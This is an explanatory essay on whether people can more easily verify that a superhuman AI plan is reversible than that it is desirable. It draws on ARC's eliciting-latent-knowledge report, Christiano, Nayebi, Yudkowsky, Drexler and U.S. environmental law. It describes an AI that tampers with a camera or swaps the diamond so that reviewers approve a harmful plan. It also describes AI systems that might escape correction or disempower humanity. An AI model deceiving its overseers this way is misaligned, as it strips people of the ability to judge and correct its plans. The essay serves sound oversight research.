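# Is it easier to verify that a superhuman plan is reversible than that it is desirable?

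## Two questions a reviewer can ask about a plan

A reversibility check is a possible way for people to supervise AI systems whose plans they cannot fully evaluate. Reviewers ask whether, after the plan has run, people could still restore what matters or choose differently. The alternative is a desirability check, in which reviewers ask whether the plan's outcome would be good, all things considered. Most people would ask this by default. The reversibility check attracts interest because it seems to be the smaller question, which reviewers might be able to answer even when they cannot answer the larger one. People disagree about whether it is smaller.

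In this report, the planner is the AI system that proposes a plan, and the reviewer is the person or group who approves or rejects it, possibly with help from other AI systems. A planner is superhuman if it foresees and designs more than its reviewers can follow, so the term is relative to the reviewers.

### Who proposes and who chooses

Both checks are useful only if someone sees the plan before it runs. Eric Drexler described an arrangement that guarantees this, which he called the open agency model. He contrasted it with an older picture of advanced AI as a single agent that is powerful and possibly deceptive. Such an agent acts on internal goals and plans that people may be unable to read, and it may do so despite opposition.

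Drexler compares the two pictures on goals, plans, actions and control. In an open agency, people set goals by prompting several generative models (systems that, like today's language models, produce many different outputs on request). The models return several plans, most of which will be discarded. Independent critics, which may also be AI systems, compare the plans and help to select one. Task-oriented agents then carry out the actions in increments, with schedules and budgets. Control comes from separate monitors, whose findings lead to revisions of the plan. His examples are large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. In a companion essay, *Role Architectures*, he writes that "choice is a human function" and that AI systems support it with evaluation and explanation.

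The model divides work into roles and doesn't limit how capable the systems filling them can be. A very capable AI system could write the plan, and another copy could criticise it. In his later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler claims that this pattern scales to superintelligent abilities in every role. He argues from human institutions, which send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands everything about a spacecraft.

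The comparison is fair up to a point. An official who approves a launch can find an engineer who understands the doubtful valve and can explain it, but with a superhuman planner there may be no such engineer. Drexler allows for some of this, noting that the systems downstream must be able to interpret a plan as actions, while people can interpret it only "with caveats". He treats poorly explained plans as good candidates for rejection. A plan with a good explanation and bad consequences could still pass this test, so the person choosing still needs some standard to choose by.

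### Why the outcome may be beyond judgement

Desirability, the obvious standard for judging a plan, can fail at two separate points. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes both.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the running example of an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The system searches over many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each, and runs the sequence with the best-looking prediction. A person can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated, so the person judges the predicted picture instead. A complicated sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted picture would still look fine, so the reviewer would approve a plan that loses the diamond. The reviewer makes this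 mistake because they don't know what the plan will do, even though the system's predictive model may well contain that information.

Even if someone solved that problem and the system answered every plain factual question honestly, Christiano and colleagues think the question "how good are the consequences?" would be well beyond what it could settle for its users. Over long futures, the answer would depend on facts that nobody could yet explain to the reviewer and on concepts that people do not have. They mention the moral standing of an alien form of life. A reviewer might know everything about how the creature behaves and still not know whether what happens to it matters.

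The philosopher Nick Bostrom isolates this second failure with a thought experiment in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A fully reliable genie offers humanity any future it wishes for, and everyone agrees on the wish. Humanity could still choose a future that seems the most desirable at the time but is in fact dismally flawed, and no improvement in prediction would prevent that mistake.

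Bostrom argues that if people are that unsure of their aims, they have reason to protect their ability to recognise value and to steer towards it later. ARC's report similarly describes AI systems that keep people safe and preserve option value (the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known). A comment in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report* adds that the world may grow strange faster than people can understand it, and that answers to narrow, unambiguous questions could help keep their immediate surroundings intelligible while they deliberate. A reversibility check applies this thinking to one plan at a time. The reviewer doesn't need to know which future is best, as long as the plan leaves people able to find out and act on it.

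### What counts as undoing a plan

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful actions by AI agents, starts from an exact definition of reversibility used in automated planning research. Suppose an action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*. The action is reversible if some sequence of actions π, called the undo plan, leads from *s′* back to *s*. Outside textbook problems, nobody gets back to exactly *s*, so an undo plan may also lead to a state close enough to it, which leaves open who decides what is close enough.

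The definition requires only that π exists, not that anyone knows π or has the resources or permission to carry it out. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) partly fills this gap for software agents that edit files, databases and access rights. It sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party responsible for the action must already have the power to restore that state without another person's intervention. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

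The condition about outsiders is hard to meet. For example, deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. On this strict reading, hardly any plan that affects public life can be undone exactly, and most of what people call reversible is reversible only in a weaker sense.

Hence the distinction between restoration and compensation. Restoration brings the earlier state back. Compensation makes up for a change that remains, as a refund does for a purchase. Waghmare and Sufi build the distinction into a scale of five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

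| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The three requirements for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the responsible party accepts, at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
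| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The burden of undoing an action matters at the lower end of this scale. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which borrows its categories from the theory of long database transactions, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating would be prohibitively burdensome. Lock-in is similarly defined as a state that people can no longer leave, or that would be prohibitively burdensome to leave. Lock-in is compatible with the existence of π, since people may know the way back but lack the means to take it.

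Waghmare and Sufi also warn against letting an agent act freely just because "there is an undo command". They want a record, the authority to use it, a verified recovery path, protection for whatever other people did in the meantime, and an assurance that no irreversible effects escaped. They also distinguish reversibility from severity. An action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm before then.

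A reversibility check covers both whether people can go back to an earlier state and whether they can choose differently. Bostrom's image of a rocket in mid-air shows why the second part matters. The rocket could burn just enough fuel to hover, which would prolong its present state, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. To keep its prospects open, it has to climb. Some earlier states are similarly unsustainable, so a plan that can always return people to one of them preserves rather little.

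### The fish in the lake

Suppose a town has a lake that turns green with algae every summer. A planner proposes to release a species of fish that feeds on the algae, and forecasts clear water within three years. It also supplies a plan to undo the release by netting the adult fish and then draining the shallow bays where they spawn, so that the eggs die.

A reviewer who runs a desirability check has to find out whether the algae will go and what else will happen. The fish may eat the young of a native minnow. Clear water may let sunlight reach the bottom, causing weeds to grow there. The reviewer has to find these side effects, which are consequences outside the plan's stated goal, before weighing them. Some residents want to swim, while others care about the minnow or what the scheme costs, and the reviewer has to reach a verdict on the whole plan.

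A reviewer checking reversibility starts with the undo plan. Would netting still work once the fish have bred for five years? Will the town still have the boats, the money and the legal right to drain the bays? Could the fish leave through the outlet stream before anyone decides to remove them? Even complete removal may not bring the minnow back. The town could restock from a neighbouring lake, but whether that would restore what was lost or only compensate for it depends on whether people cared about minnows in general or about that particular population.

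A plan can also become harder to reverse over time. Suppose that a fishing trade grows up around the new species. Removing the fish would then destroy livelihoods that did not exist when the reviewer approved the plan. Netting them might be as easy as ever, but no council might dare to order it. Waghmare and Sufi describe the same problem with an ordinary file, where restoring the saved copy can erase a colleague's later work.

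These questions involve three kinds of knowledge. A *forecast* covers what will happen with the algae, the weeds and the minnow. A *valuation* is a judgement of how good or bad all that is. The *remaining options* are what people could still do afterwards if they wanted to. A reviewer needs the forecast and the valuation to check desirability, and needs to know the remaining options to check reversibility. The main dispute is whether anyone can know the remaining options without the forecast and the valuation.

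The lake example partly supports both answers. To know whether netting will work, the reviewer must know how fast the fish breed and whether they can escape, which is part of the forecast. To know whether the undo plan restores what matters, the reviewer must judge how much the minnow matters, which is part of the valuation. But if the outlet has a reliable barrier and netting has worked in similar lakes, the reviewer might not have to consider the weeds or the sunlight, and need not decide how much a summer's swimming is worth.

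Either check can produce a false pass, the approval of a plan that lacks the property in question. If the reviewer approves the fish as desirable and the lake ends up worse, the town can still recover, provided the removal works. The town loses that fallback too if the reviewer approves the fish as reversible when they are already in the river. A plan that spoils the lake for two summers but then lets the town undo all the damage is correctly approved as reversible, even if it is unwelcome. Conversely, a campaign that wiped out a disease for good would fail a strict reversibility check, though most people would want it.

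The lake plan is also easier to review than a superhuman plan would be. It has only a few steps, and they involve familiar things like fish and nets. A superhuman plan would have far more steps, many of them unlike anything its reviewers had seen, with effects that depend on one another. Its undo plan would come from the same planner and could be just as hard to follow. There are three positions on whether reversibility is easier to check than desirability for such plans.

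- It is easier, because a reviewer can confirm that a way back exists without working out everything the plan will do or settling what would be best.
- It is no easier, because confirming a way back takes the same forecast of consequences and the same judgement of what matters.
- It is easier only when people carry out the plan in stages, observing the results and keeping the chance to stop after each one.

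## The case that reversibility is easier to check

People who think a reviewer can confirm that a plan is reversible without deciding what would be best draw much of their support from ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues were asking how to give a powerful AI system its goals, which is different from approving a plan. But they described in some detail how people could use such a system while leaving the hardest questions of value open, and a reversibility check depends on people being able to do this.

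### Narrow questions and a chain of judges

ARC hopes to get honest answers to what it calls narrow questions. A question is narrow if it already means something to the person asking it, and if the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood the situation. One example is "Is the person on camera the same one who was there yesterday?" The honest answer is no if someone has swapped in an actor or pointed the camera at a film. The AI system has to let people know that the ordinary story, in which the person went about their day and a working camera recorded it, is false, but it doesn't have to explain how the trick works.

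"How good are the consequences of this action?" isn't a narrow question, so Christiano and colleagues propose an indirect route to an answer, which they call indirect normativity. Instead of stating what is good, they describe a process by which people could come to find out. They suppose that someone has already solved the problem of getting honest answers to narrow questions, and then proceed in four steps:

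1. A person today compares possible versions of themselves about a day ahead. In one possible world the AI system locked the door, and in another it didn't. The person asks narrow questions about each version, such as whether they have eaten and whether they really are as they appear.
2. The person picks the version they would most trust to judge next. By default this is their own near-future self, but they may prefer somebody wiser.
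3. The chosen person makes the same kind of choice about who comes next, and the process repeats many times.
4. People late in the chain have had time to learn what the first person couldn't have understood, so they can judge distant consequences. The system takes the action that it predicts the last of them would like.

Everyone early in the chain makes only a local judgement about whom to trust, much like the ones people make when deciding what to do tomorrow.

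The later people don't exist when the system acts, so it has to predict their views. Christiano and colleagues think a rough prediction is enough, because future people would be unhappy to find themselves without power, whatever else they want. The system can keep them safe, acquire influence on their behalf that would serve many purposes, and use it once they have decided what they want. In practice, then, a system following this elaborate definition of a good outcome would mostly preserve option value.

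Christiano later put the aim more simply, telling a reader that he would be happy if AI gave people the time, space and safety to figure out what they want, while its actions in the world preserved option value. He added that people should decide when and how AI enters their deliberations, and that this shouldn't depend on competitive pressure to deploy a system.

This supports one half of the case well, because it gives a reasonably concrete account of how people could put off the question of what is good. The other half is whether anyone can tell that a plan preserves their options. Here ARC mostly relies on an openly stated assumption that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI system pursues complex plans to gain influence and retain option value. A sceptic about reversibility checks doubts something very close to that assumption.

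The objections also come at different times. In ARC's scheme, the later people judge predicted futures, so their predicted objections can lead the system to reject an action before taking it. With a reversibility check, real people object after the plan has run, and they can act on their objections only if the undo plan works.

One argument in ARC's report applies directly to reversibility. Christiano and colleagues say that if the world is going well, it will be clear that people are alive, healthy and happy, so any doubt about this means something has already gone wrong. A reviewer could similarly treat an unclear answer about reversibility as a failure. This rule would be useless for desirability, because unclear answers are normal there and a reviewer who followed it would reject almost every ambitious plan.

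### The undo plan as evidence

Some claims come with a certificate, meaning evidence that makes the claim easier to check than to establish from scratch. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone given the certificate, 89 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

A single working undo plan proves that a plan is reversible, so the planner can do the hard work of finding the undo plan and leave the reviewer to check it. By contrast, a plan is desirable, all things considered, only if no consequence that the reviewer has overlooked outweighs its benefits. Even if the planner listed benefits and harms at any length and the reviewer confirmed every entry, neither would have shown that the list was complete. A single dreadful consequence missing from it might be enough to make the plan undesirable.

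Completeness is a problem for undo plans too. An undo plan has to restore everything that matters, and it has to work from the state the original plan actually leaves behind, which may differ from the one the planner forecast. Checking an undo plan is therefore harder than checking a multiplication, and much of the dispute is about how much harder. Supporters can reply that the reviewer may put the burden of proof on the planner and reject any plan that lacks an undo plan people can follow. The reviewer's ignorance would then lead to rejected plans more often than to disasters. This is an advantage when doing nothing is tolerable, but a smaller one if, say, the algae in the lake are poisoning the town's drinking water.

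In the lake example, the town could show the planner's undo plan to someone who has cleared a similar lake, or test it in a fenced-off cove.

But this certificate covers only the removal of the fish. If residents also want to be able to bring back the native minnow, the planner must add a way to do that, perhaps a breeding stock that the town keeps in tanks from before the release. Each thing that people want to be able to recover lengthens the undo plan that the reviewer must check. The list of those things is still far shorter for a lake than a list of everything the fish might do, but the two lists might be about the same length for a plan that reorganises an economy.

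A reviewer can also limit the question to a fixed period, and a result about AI agents suggests that this makes it easier to answer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker may have modified will ever escape human correction. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem (deciding, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops), which is impossible. Over a fixed, finite horizon, however, an auditor can certify safety with a randomised method that runs in polynomial time. Nayebi suggests repeating short audits, each covering some thousands of tokens, the small units of text that language models process.

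The theorem is about the behaviour of agents and doesn't cover what a plan does to a lake. A time limit would also simplify many other questions, including some about desirability, but it seems to suit reversibility better. If the town knows it can remove the fish at any point in the next five years, that knowledge is useful even if nobody can say anything about year six, because the town can review the decision before then. Knowing that the lake will be pleasant for five years doesn't protect the town in the same way.

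### Agreement without shared aims

The certificate argument would apply even to a single reviewer with settled values. In most real cases, many people have a stake and want different things. Residents who want to swim, those who care about the minnow and those who worry about the bill may never agree on whether the fish are a good idea. All of them could still support requiring that the town be able to remove the fish, because whoever loses the vote this year keeps a chance of winning a later one.

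Nayebi makes a related argument with a mathematical lower bound. In *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, his summary of two of his papers, he models alignment as a conversation. There are N agents, who may be people or AI systems. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, they approximately agree on M separate objectives. Even if every agent reasons perfectly and has unlimited computing power, in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

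M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of information, where ε is the remaining disagreement they will tolerate. Doubling the number of values doubles this minimum. Nayebi concludes that designers shouldn't aim at all human values. They should choose a small target that nearly everyone can accept without agreeing on ethics. His candidate is corrigibility, which means that an AI system stays open to correction, shutdown and modification.

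Corrigibility is a property of an AI system, while a reversibility check concerns the effects of a plan, so the bound supports the check only by analogy. But Nayebi's design connects the two ideas. It gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, and the fourth penalises actions that change how well a varied set of other goals could still be met. His proofs don't depend on which goals the designer puts in the set.

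A reader of the summary asked whether "don't kill all the humans" should be added to such a short list. Nayebi replied that the fourth objective could cover it, since killing everyone would destroy many options to intervene and recover at once. If he is right, a check for lost options can detect some catastrophes without a theory of what makes them bad.

David Dalrymple (davidad) has made a similar conjecture, the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. As the post *Safety first* describes it, there is some set of features that people can understand, such that keeping them all near zero would make existential safety highly probable. Dalrymple thinks that such a specification would need little ethics. For instance, it might protect the boundary between each person and their surroundings. That would guard against violence and pandemics but not against cancer, which arises inside the boundary. The hope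 in *Safety first* is that ruling out active harm is easier than getting everything right, and that people can work out the rest later. As the cancer example shows, such a specification would leave out much that people want.

Another of Nayebi's readers questioned whether a long list of values is much of an obstacle. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, and the reader suggested that almost all human values might be deduced from it, so that designers would need to supply only a short pointer to what the model already knows. Nayebi answered that training still has to provide the information needed to tell the possibilities apart. The reader accepted this but replied that some bits are much easier to get than others, since 30 trillion tokens of text hold roughly 10¹⁵ bits.

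The reader has a good point about AI systems, because the length of the list matters less to designers if their model can learn people's values easily. But this wouldn't help the town. Even if a model could identify exactly what every resident wanted, the residents would still have to decide whose wishes should prevail.

People who agree on keeping options open can still disagree about which options deserve protection and how much to give up for them. Residents may dispute whether restocking the minnow restores the lake. The boats and the barrier cost money every year, which matters to the residents worried about the bill. If the town postpones the release until it has a better undo plan, the swimmers lose another summer. Still, this disagreement is narrower than one about what the lake is for, and the residents can settle parts of it by adding items to the undo plan.

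### One judgement in advance

Suppose reviewers approve a plan they think is good and reversible. The plan does lasting harm only if it turns out to be bad and people later can't or don't reverse it. Reviewers who can make sure a plan is reversible therefore don't have to be right about its value before it runs.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 approved plans are bad. If nobody has checked whether the plans are reversible, all 30 could do lasting harm. If reviewers judged all 100 reversible and were wrong about 10, about 3 plans would be both bad and irreversible, assuming the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. The other 27 bad plans would do damage until somebody reversed them.

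The calculation depends heavily on the two mistakes being unrelated. But plans are often bad because they have hidden irreversible effects, and a planner that searches for plans that pass may find those in which both mistakes occur.

Christiano formalizes the idea for training AI systems in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and only its average performance over a long period matters. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, collect data on them and retrain it before anything irreversibly bad happens.

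He makes this precise with three quantities. The most that a single decision can cost is ρ. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from one of them. The total number of decisions is T. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as people would want, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

The limit on the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, T. If T rises from 100 to 10,000, that limit rises tenfold, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls by 90%. Christiano argues that the total is a sum of the shortfalls at each step, and that the standard training method keeps such a sum within this limit when losses are convex, which is a simple case. He has no proof for neural networks, but he expects something similar to hold. The limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage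 that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, without claiming that the real world is low-stakes. A reviewer has to check whether the assumption holds. If the town first releases the fish in a fenced cove, they can do only modest damage before anyone notices a problem, and ρ × k is roughly that damage. If the outlet stream is open, a few fish can escape in one night and breed in the river, and nothing the town learns later will bring them back. So the reviewer has to be right about the outlet, but can be wrong about the weeds, the swimming and even the algae.

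Christiano also describes how things could go badly even if every decision is low-stakes. He imagines a world full of safeguards, where any large change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. An AI system could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand what it was doing. The situation could deteriorate gradually because people might not realize they should correct each small change, even if they were able to.

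### What later judges must be able to do

One objection is that the reversibility check seems only to postpone the judgement of value, since somebody will eventually have to decide whether the lake is better with the fish. Supporters accept this but reply that the later judges will know more. They will have seen what happened to the algae and the weeds, which the first reviewers could only forecast. They will also have had more time to think, and perhaps better tools to think with. In ARC's chain of judges, this growth in understanding is the only reason for passing the decision on.

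The reply is convincing about forecasts. A resident who has swum in the lake for three summers knows things that no reviewer could have known before the release. But the reply also assumes, among other things, that the later judges will be able to tell that something is wrong and do something about it. Christiano gave reasons to doubt both in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), where he explained why people might find it hard to take work back from AI systems. They may have no other way to do the work as efficiently, which could make opting out a very hard coordination problem. They may also be unsure how well things are going. If the town comes to rely on the planner to manage its water and lets its own lake warden go, it may lose the person who would have noticed the trouble and could have organised the netting.

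Nayebi states these assumptions exactly for a simple game in which a person can switch off an AI agent. He proved that an agent can meet his conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, or violate them and do good. To guarantee that his corrigible agent's expected benefit is at least zero, he adds two conditions from earlier work. The person must switch the agent off whenever the information they have implies that letting it act would be worse, and switching it off must not be harmful on average. In the lake example, the council would have to order the netting once the evidence implied that leaving the fish in would be worse, and life with the old green lake would have to be bearable.

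The later judges must also still be able to reason well. Christiano and colleagues assume that the people in their chain are basically reasonable, but they consider how this could fail without anybody intending it. For example, a slightly different atmosphere could impair people's judgement too slowly for an observer to notice, so that each person hands the decision to someone a little less sound. Someone could also manipulate the later judges deliberately, and ARC's narrow questions aren't designed to detect subtler manipulation.

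Christiano and colleagues regard small errors along the chain as a reasonable and essentially inevitable risk. People already make choices that shape who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions has always depended on those choices. The comparison is fair for changes at the pace of ordinary life, but it is less reassuring if a superhuman plan brings about a century of change in a year, because people then have much less time to notice that their judgement has shifted.

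Later judges may also know less about some things. Twenty years after the release, residents will know whether the weeds spread, but few will remember a lake full of minnows, and those who grew up fishing there may think of the new species as part of the place. They might decide to keep the fish because they understand the lake better than the first reviewers did, or because they have got used to the fish. The first reviewers can't entirely avoid the question of whether to trust that decision. In ARC's scheme, the first person has to choose whom to trust with the next decision, and a town that leaves its future residents to judge the value of the fish has made the same choice.

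## The case that it is no easier, and the record of human foresight

Residents who decide in twenty years that they don't want the fish can remove them only if netting still works. A reviewer has to predict before the release whether it will. Opponents of reversibility checks argue that this prediction takes as much foresight as judging whether the release is desirable, and perhaps more.

### The way back starts from the outcome

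An undo plan has to work from *s′*, the state that the original plan actually leaves behind. The reviewer may be able to confirm that it works from the state the planner predicts, but that check is only as reliable as the prediction, and a desirability check would depend on the same prediction.

In the lake example, the undo plan works only if the adult fish swim in open water and spawn in the shallow bays. If clear water lets weeds spread across the lake bed, nets will snag, and the fish may spawn among the weeds in deeper water, where draining the bays wouldn't kill the eggs. A reviewer who ignored the weeds because they seemed to matter only to swimmers would have missed that they could prevent the town from removing the fish.

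Supporters can reply that an undo plan doesn't need an exact forecast. Draining the whole lake would kill the fish with or without weeds. A reviewer can ask for an undo plan that works from every state the original plan might plausibly leave behind. Cruder undo plans work from more states, but they tend to restore less, since draining the lake kills everything else in it too. Someone also has to decide which states to consider, and while a reviewer will include a lake with more weeds than expected, they can't include a state that nobody has imagined.

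The set is hardest to draw up when a plan changes the people and institutions that would have to undo it. The boats, the budget and the council's legal powers are part of *s′*. Releasing fish hardly affects them, but a plan to reorganise an economy would change who has money and who makes the law, so forecasting whether it could be undone would require forecasting much of its outcome. The shared-forecast argument is therefore strong for such plans and weaker for releasing fish into the lake.

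### One overlooked loss

A judgement that a plan is desirable can still be right when reviewers have made many mistakes. If they overlook a benefit, a good plan is better than they thought, and if they overlook a modest harm, the benefits may still outweigh it. But a verdict that the plan is reversible covers every consequence that matters, so one permanent loss that the reviewers missed makes it false, however many other losses people could reverse.

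Suppose reviewers list 200 things that people want to be able to recover, and judge all of them recoverable. If each judgement has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all 200 are recoverable is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For ten things, it would be about 90%.

This argument is strongest against a strict check. Reviewers who accept compensation for small losses and require restoration only for a few large ones have fewer losses to check, and a much better chance of being right about all of them. But they must make a value judgement about which losses are small. The contrast with desirability also disappears for the worst mistakes, because an overlooked catastrophe would make it wrong to call the plan either reversible or desirable.

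### What a small trial leaves out

If the town tries the fish in a fenced cove, it can watch the algae clear, but not the fish spreading down the river or a fishing trade growing up around them, because neither will happen there.

Refrigeration is a real case. Around 1930, manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as coolants because they are neither flammable nor very toxic. An afternoon's trial of one machine would have shown almost all of the benefit. It couldn't have shown that millions of machines and spray cans would release enough gas to thin the ozone layer, which the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted only in 1974. Switching the machines off would not have brought back the gas that had already escaped. Governments agreed to phase the chemicals out, and the ozone layer is recovering, but this will take many decades.

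Benefits can depend on scale too. A vaccination campaign protects unvaccinated people only once enough of their neighbours have had the vaccine. Some permanent harms appear in even the smallest trial, as they would if every minnow in the cove died within a month. So trials aren't always better at revealing benefits than at revealing permanent harm. But the opponents need to show only that a trial can look entirely successful while missing an irreversible effect, as happened with the coolants. Expanding the trial in stages would help if the harm appeared before the expansion was complete, which depends mostly on how long the harm takes to appear.

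### Whether people can check any plan that matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes a more extreme position. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), he says people could not check any plan powerful enough to make the world safe. He calls an action that powerful a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that people can't perform such an act themselves. A plan for one must therefore use something the AI system knows and they don't, even if it is only that this sequence of actions produces the result they want. People then can't work out all the effects of that sequence from their own knowledge. If they could, he argues, the system would be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use only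 after people have checked it.

He compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century who see a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physical laws they don't know. The example supports both sides of the dispute about reversibility. A thirteenth-century household could have learned that switching the machine off stops the cold air, even without understanding how it works. But they would not have known that leaking coolant might damage the atmosphere.

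Yudkowsky's premise is that people can't foresee *all* the results of a powerful plan. That premise rules out a reversibility check only if the check has to cover all the results, as the argument about overlooked losses implies it does. A reviewer may still be able to find out whether one particular thing can be restored, if that is all the reviewer needs to know.

Christiano replied in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted much of Yudkowsky's case, including a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. But he called the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, verifying research and development work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. He also expects AI systems to help reviewers find problems in ideas before the systems become catastrophically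 dangerous.

People who side with Christiano point out that an average researcher can recognise an important paper without being able to write one, and that testing a computer chip is far easier than designing it. Their critics answer that most of the work of checking is often knowing which questions to ask, which takes the same expertise as doing the job. A customer can see that a program runs without noticing that nobody will be able to modify it later. Subtle errors can also survive expert scrutiny. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. An author who wants to mislead can make such flaws more common.

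John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this disagreement explains most of the difference between his views and Christiano's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he assumes verifying solutions is generally easy, the rest of his picture of AI looks mostly like Christiano's.

Christiano's reply is persuasive against the claim that nobody can check anything important. It is weaker evidence that reversibility is easier to verify than desirability, because experience in research is equally relevant to checking both. Many of the best examples also involve testing something that already exists. An engineer can run a chip and throw it away if it fails, but a reviewer can't test a plan with permanent effects that way and has to rely on the design, which is usually harder to verify.

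### Ten thousand small changes

An older argument from online forums about AI concerns what reviewers get to see. Suppose an AI system plans to make ten thousand tiny changes to the world, each harmless alone, but some combination of them would be catastrophic. No person can read the full list of predicted consequences, so the system has to summarize it. According to the argument, the system can do that well only if it already knows which details matter morally, and in that case it would hardly need a reviewer.

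One reply is that people often know that a detail might matter without knowing how much. A mechanic can tell a customer that a repair costs 200 dollars without knowing whether the customer would rather have the car or the money. A waitress who doesn't know whether a customer is allergic to peanuts can still mention that the ice cream contains them. The person who made the argument conceded that they had no good answer to this.

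The reply shows that writing a summary takes less knowledge of people's values than making a final decision. But the waitress has a short list of ingredients and knows that peanuts are a common allergy. A planner that mentioned everything possibly important among ten thousand changes would produce a very long list of harmless-looking entries, and the reviewer would still have to find the dangerous combination.

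A reversibility check could shorten the list, because the planner would have to report only the changes that people couldn't undo. This helps if each of those changes is irreversible on its own, but fails if people could undo each change alone and only the combination is permanent. For example, a town might sell its boats one year, dismiss its lake warden the next and later let its right to drain the bays lapse. The planner would have to recognise the combination as a loss worth reporting, and then report it.

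### What American law asks agencies to foresee

Officials have been writing forecasts of permanent effects for more than fifty years. Under the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, a federal agency that proposes a major action with significant environmental effects must first publish a detailed statement about it. As amended through July 2025, the Act requires the statement to cover five subjects:

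- the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects;
- the foreseeable adverse effects that the agency can't avoid;
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including the harm that might follow from doing nothing;
- the relationship between local short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve.

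The fifth subject is close to a reversibility check, but Congress has narrowed it. The earlier wording covered commitments of "resources" of any kind, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023, as Mondaq's *NEPA Amendments Aim To Streamline Environmental Review* explains. Under the new wording, an agency must list the public money or timber that it can't get back, but the fifth subject no longer expressly covers a private owner's woodland. Damage to the woodland could still count among the foreseeable effects.

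The Act also lets the sponsor of a project draft the statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must then evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for its contents. A reviewer is in much the same position as the agency when a planner supplies its own undo plan.

In December 2026 President Trump signed a law that streamlines environmental reviews and limits legal challenges to projects, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, writes that the bill as introduced would have told agencies to leave out effects they considered speculative or separated from the project by time or place. Such limits make a review faster and more predictable, but they also exclude the kind of effect on which reversibility often depends. In the lake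 example, a review with these limits could leave out the speculative risk that a few fish escape into a river years later and miles downstream, even though an escape would make the release permanent.

A substitute text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, describes the environmental statement as an informational document and says that the Act mandates no particular outcome. American courts had long read the Act that way. An agency that finds its action would cause an irreversible loss may therefore record the loss and still proceed.

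### How well the forecasts came true

Researchers have compared such statements with what happened in finished projects. Their audits test the forecasts that judgments of reversibility would depend on, though not the judgments themselves.

In the best-known American audit, *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher checked 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements against evidence from the projects. Fewer than a third of the forecasts were close to the observed effect without some qualification. Few were clearly wrong, but only because most were too vague to be proved wrong. For example, almost any result would be consistent with a forecast that a road will have "some effect" on deer.

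Ralf Buckley applied a stricter standard in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991), considering only forecasts that gave a number, concerned an important effect and could be tested against monitoring data. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Average accuracy was 33% where the real effect turned out worse than predicted, which is where a reviewer would most have needed an accurate forecast, and 53% where the effect was as predicted or milder.

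The results support the opponents of reversibility checks, with some reservations. The statements are decades old, and the models behind such forecasts have improved since. An inaccurate forecast can also support a correct decision, since a reviewer may be right to approve a dam even if it holds back twice as much silt as expected. But an audit that starts from a list of predictions can easily miss the effects nobody predicted, which are the ones that worry the opponents most.

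### Insects released against weeds

Biological control of weeds has a much better record. When a foreign plant spreads out of control, scientists look in its native region for an insect that eats it, and release the insect where the plant has spread. If the insect establishes itself, nobody can remove it, so regulators are approving an irreversible step based on a forecast.

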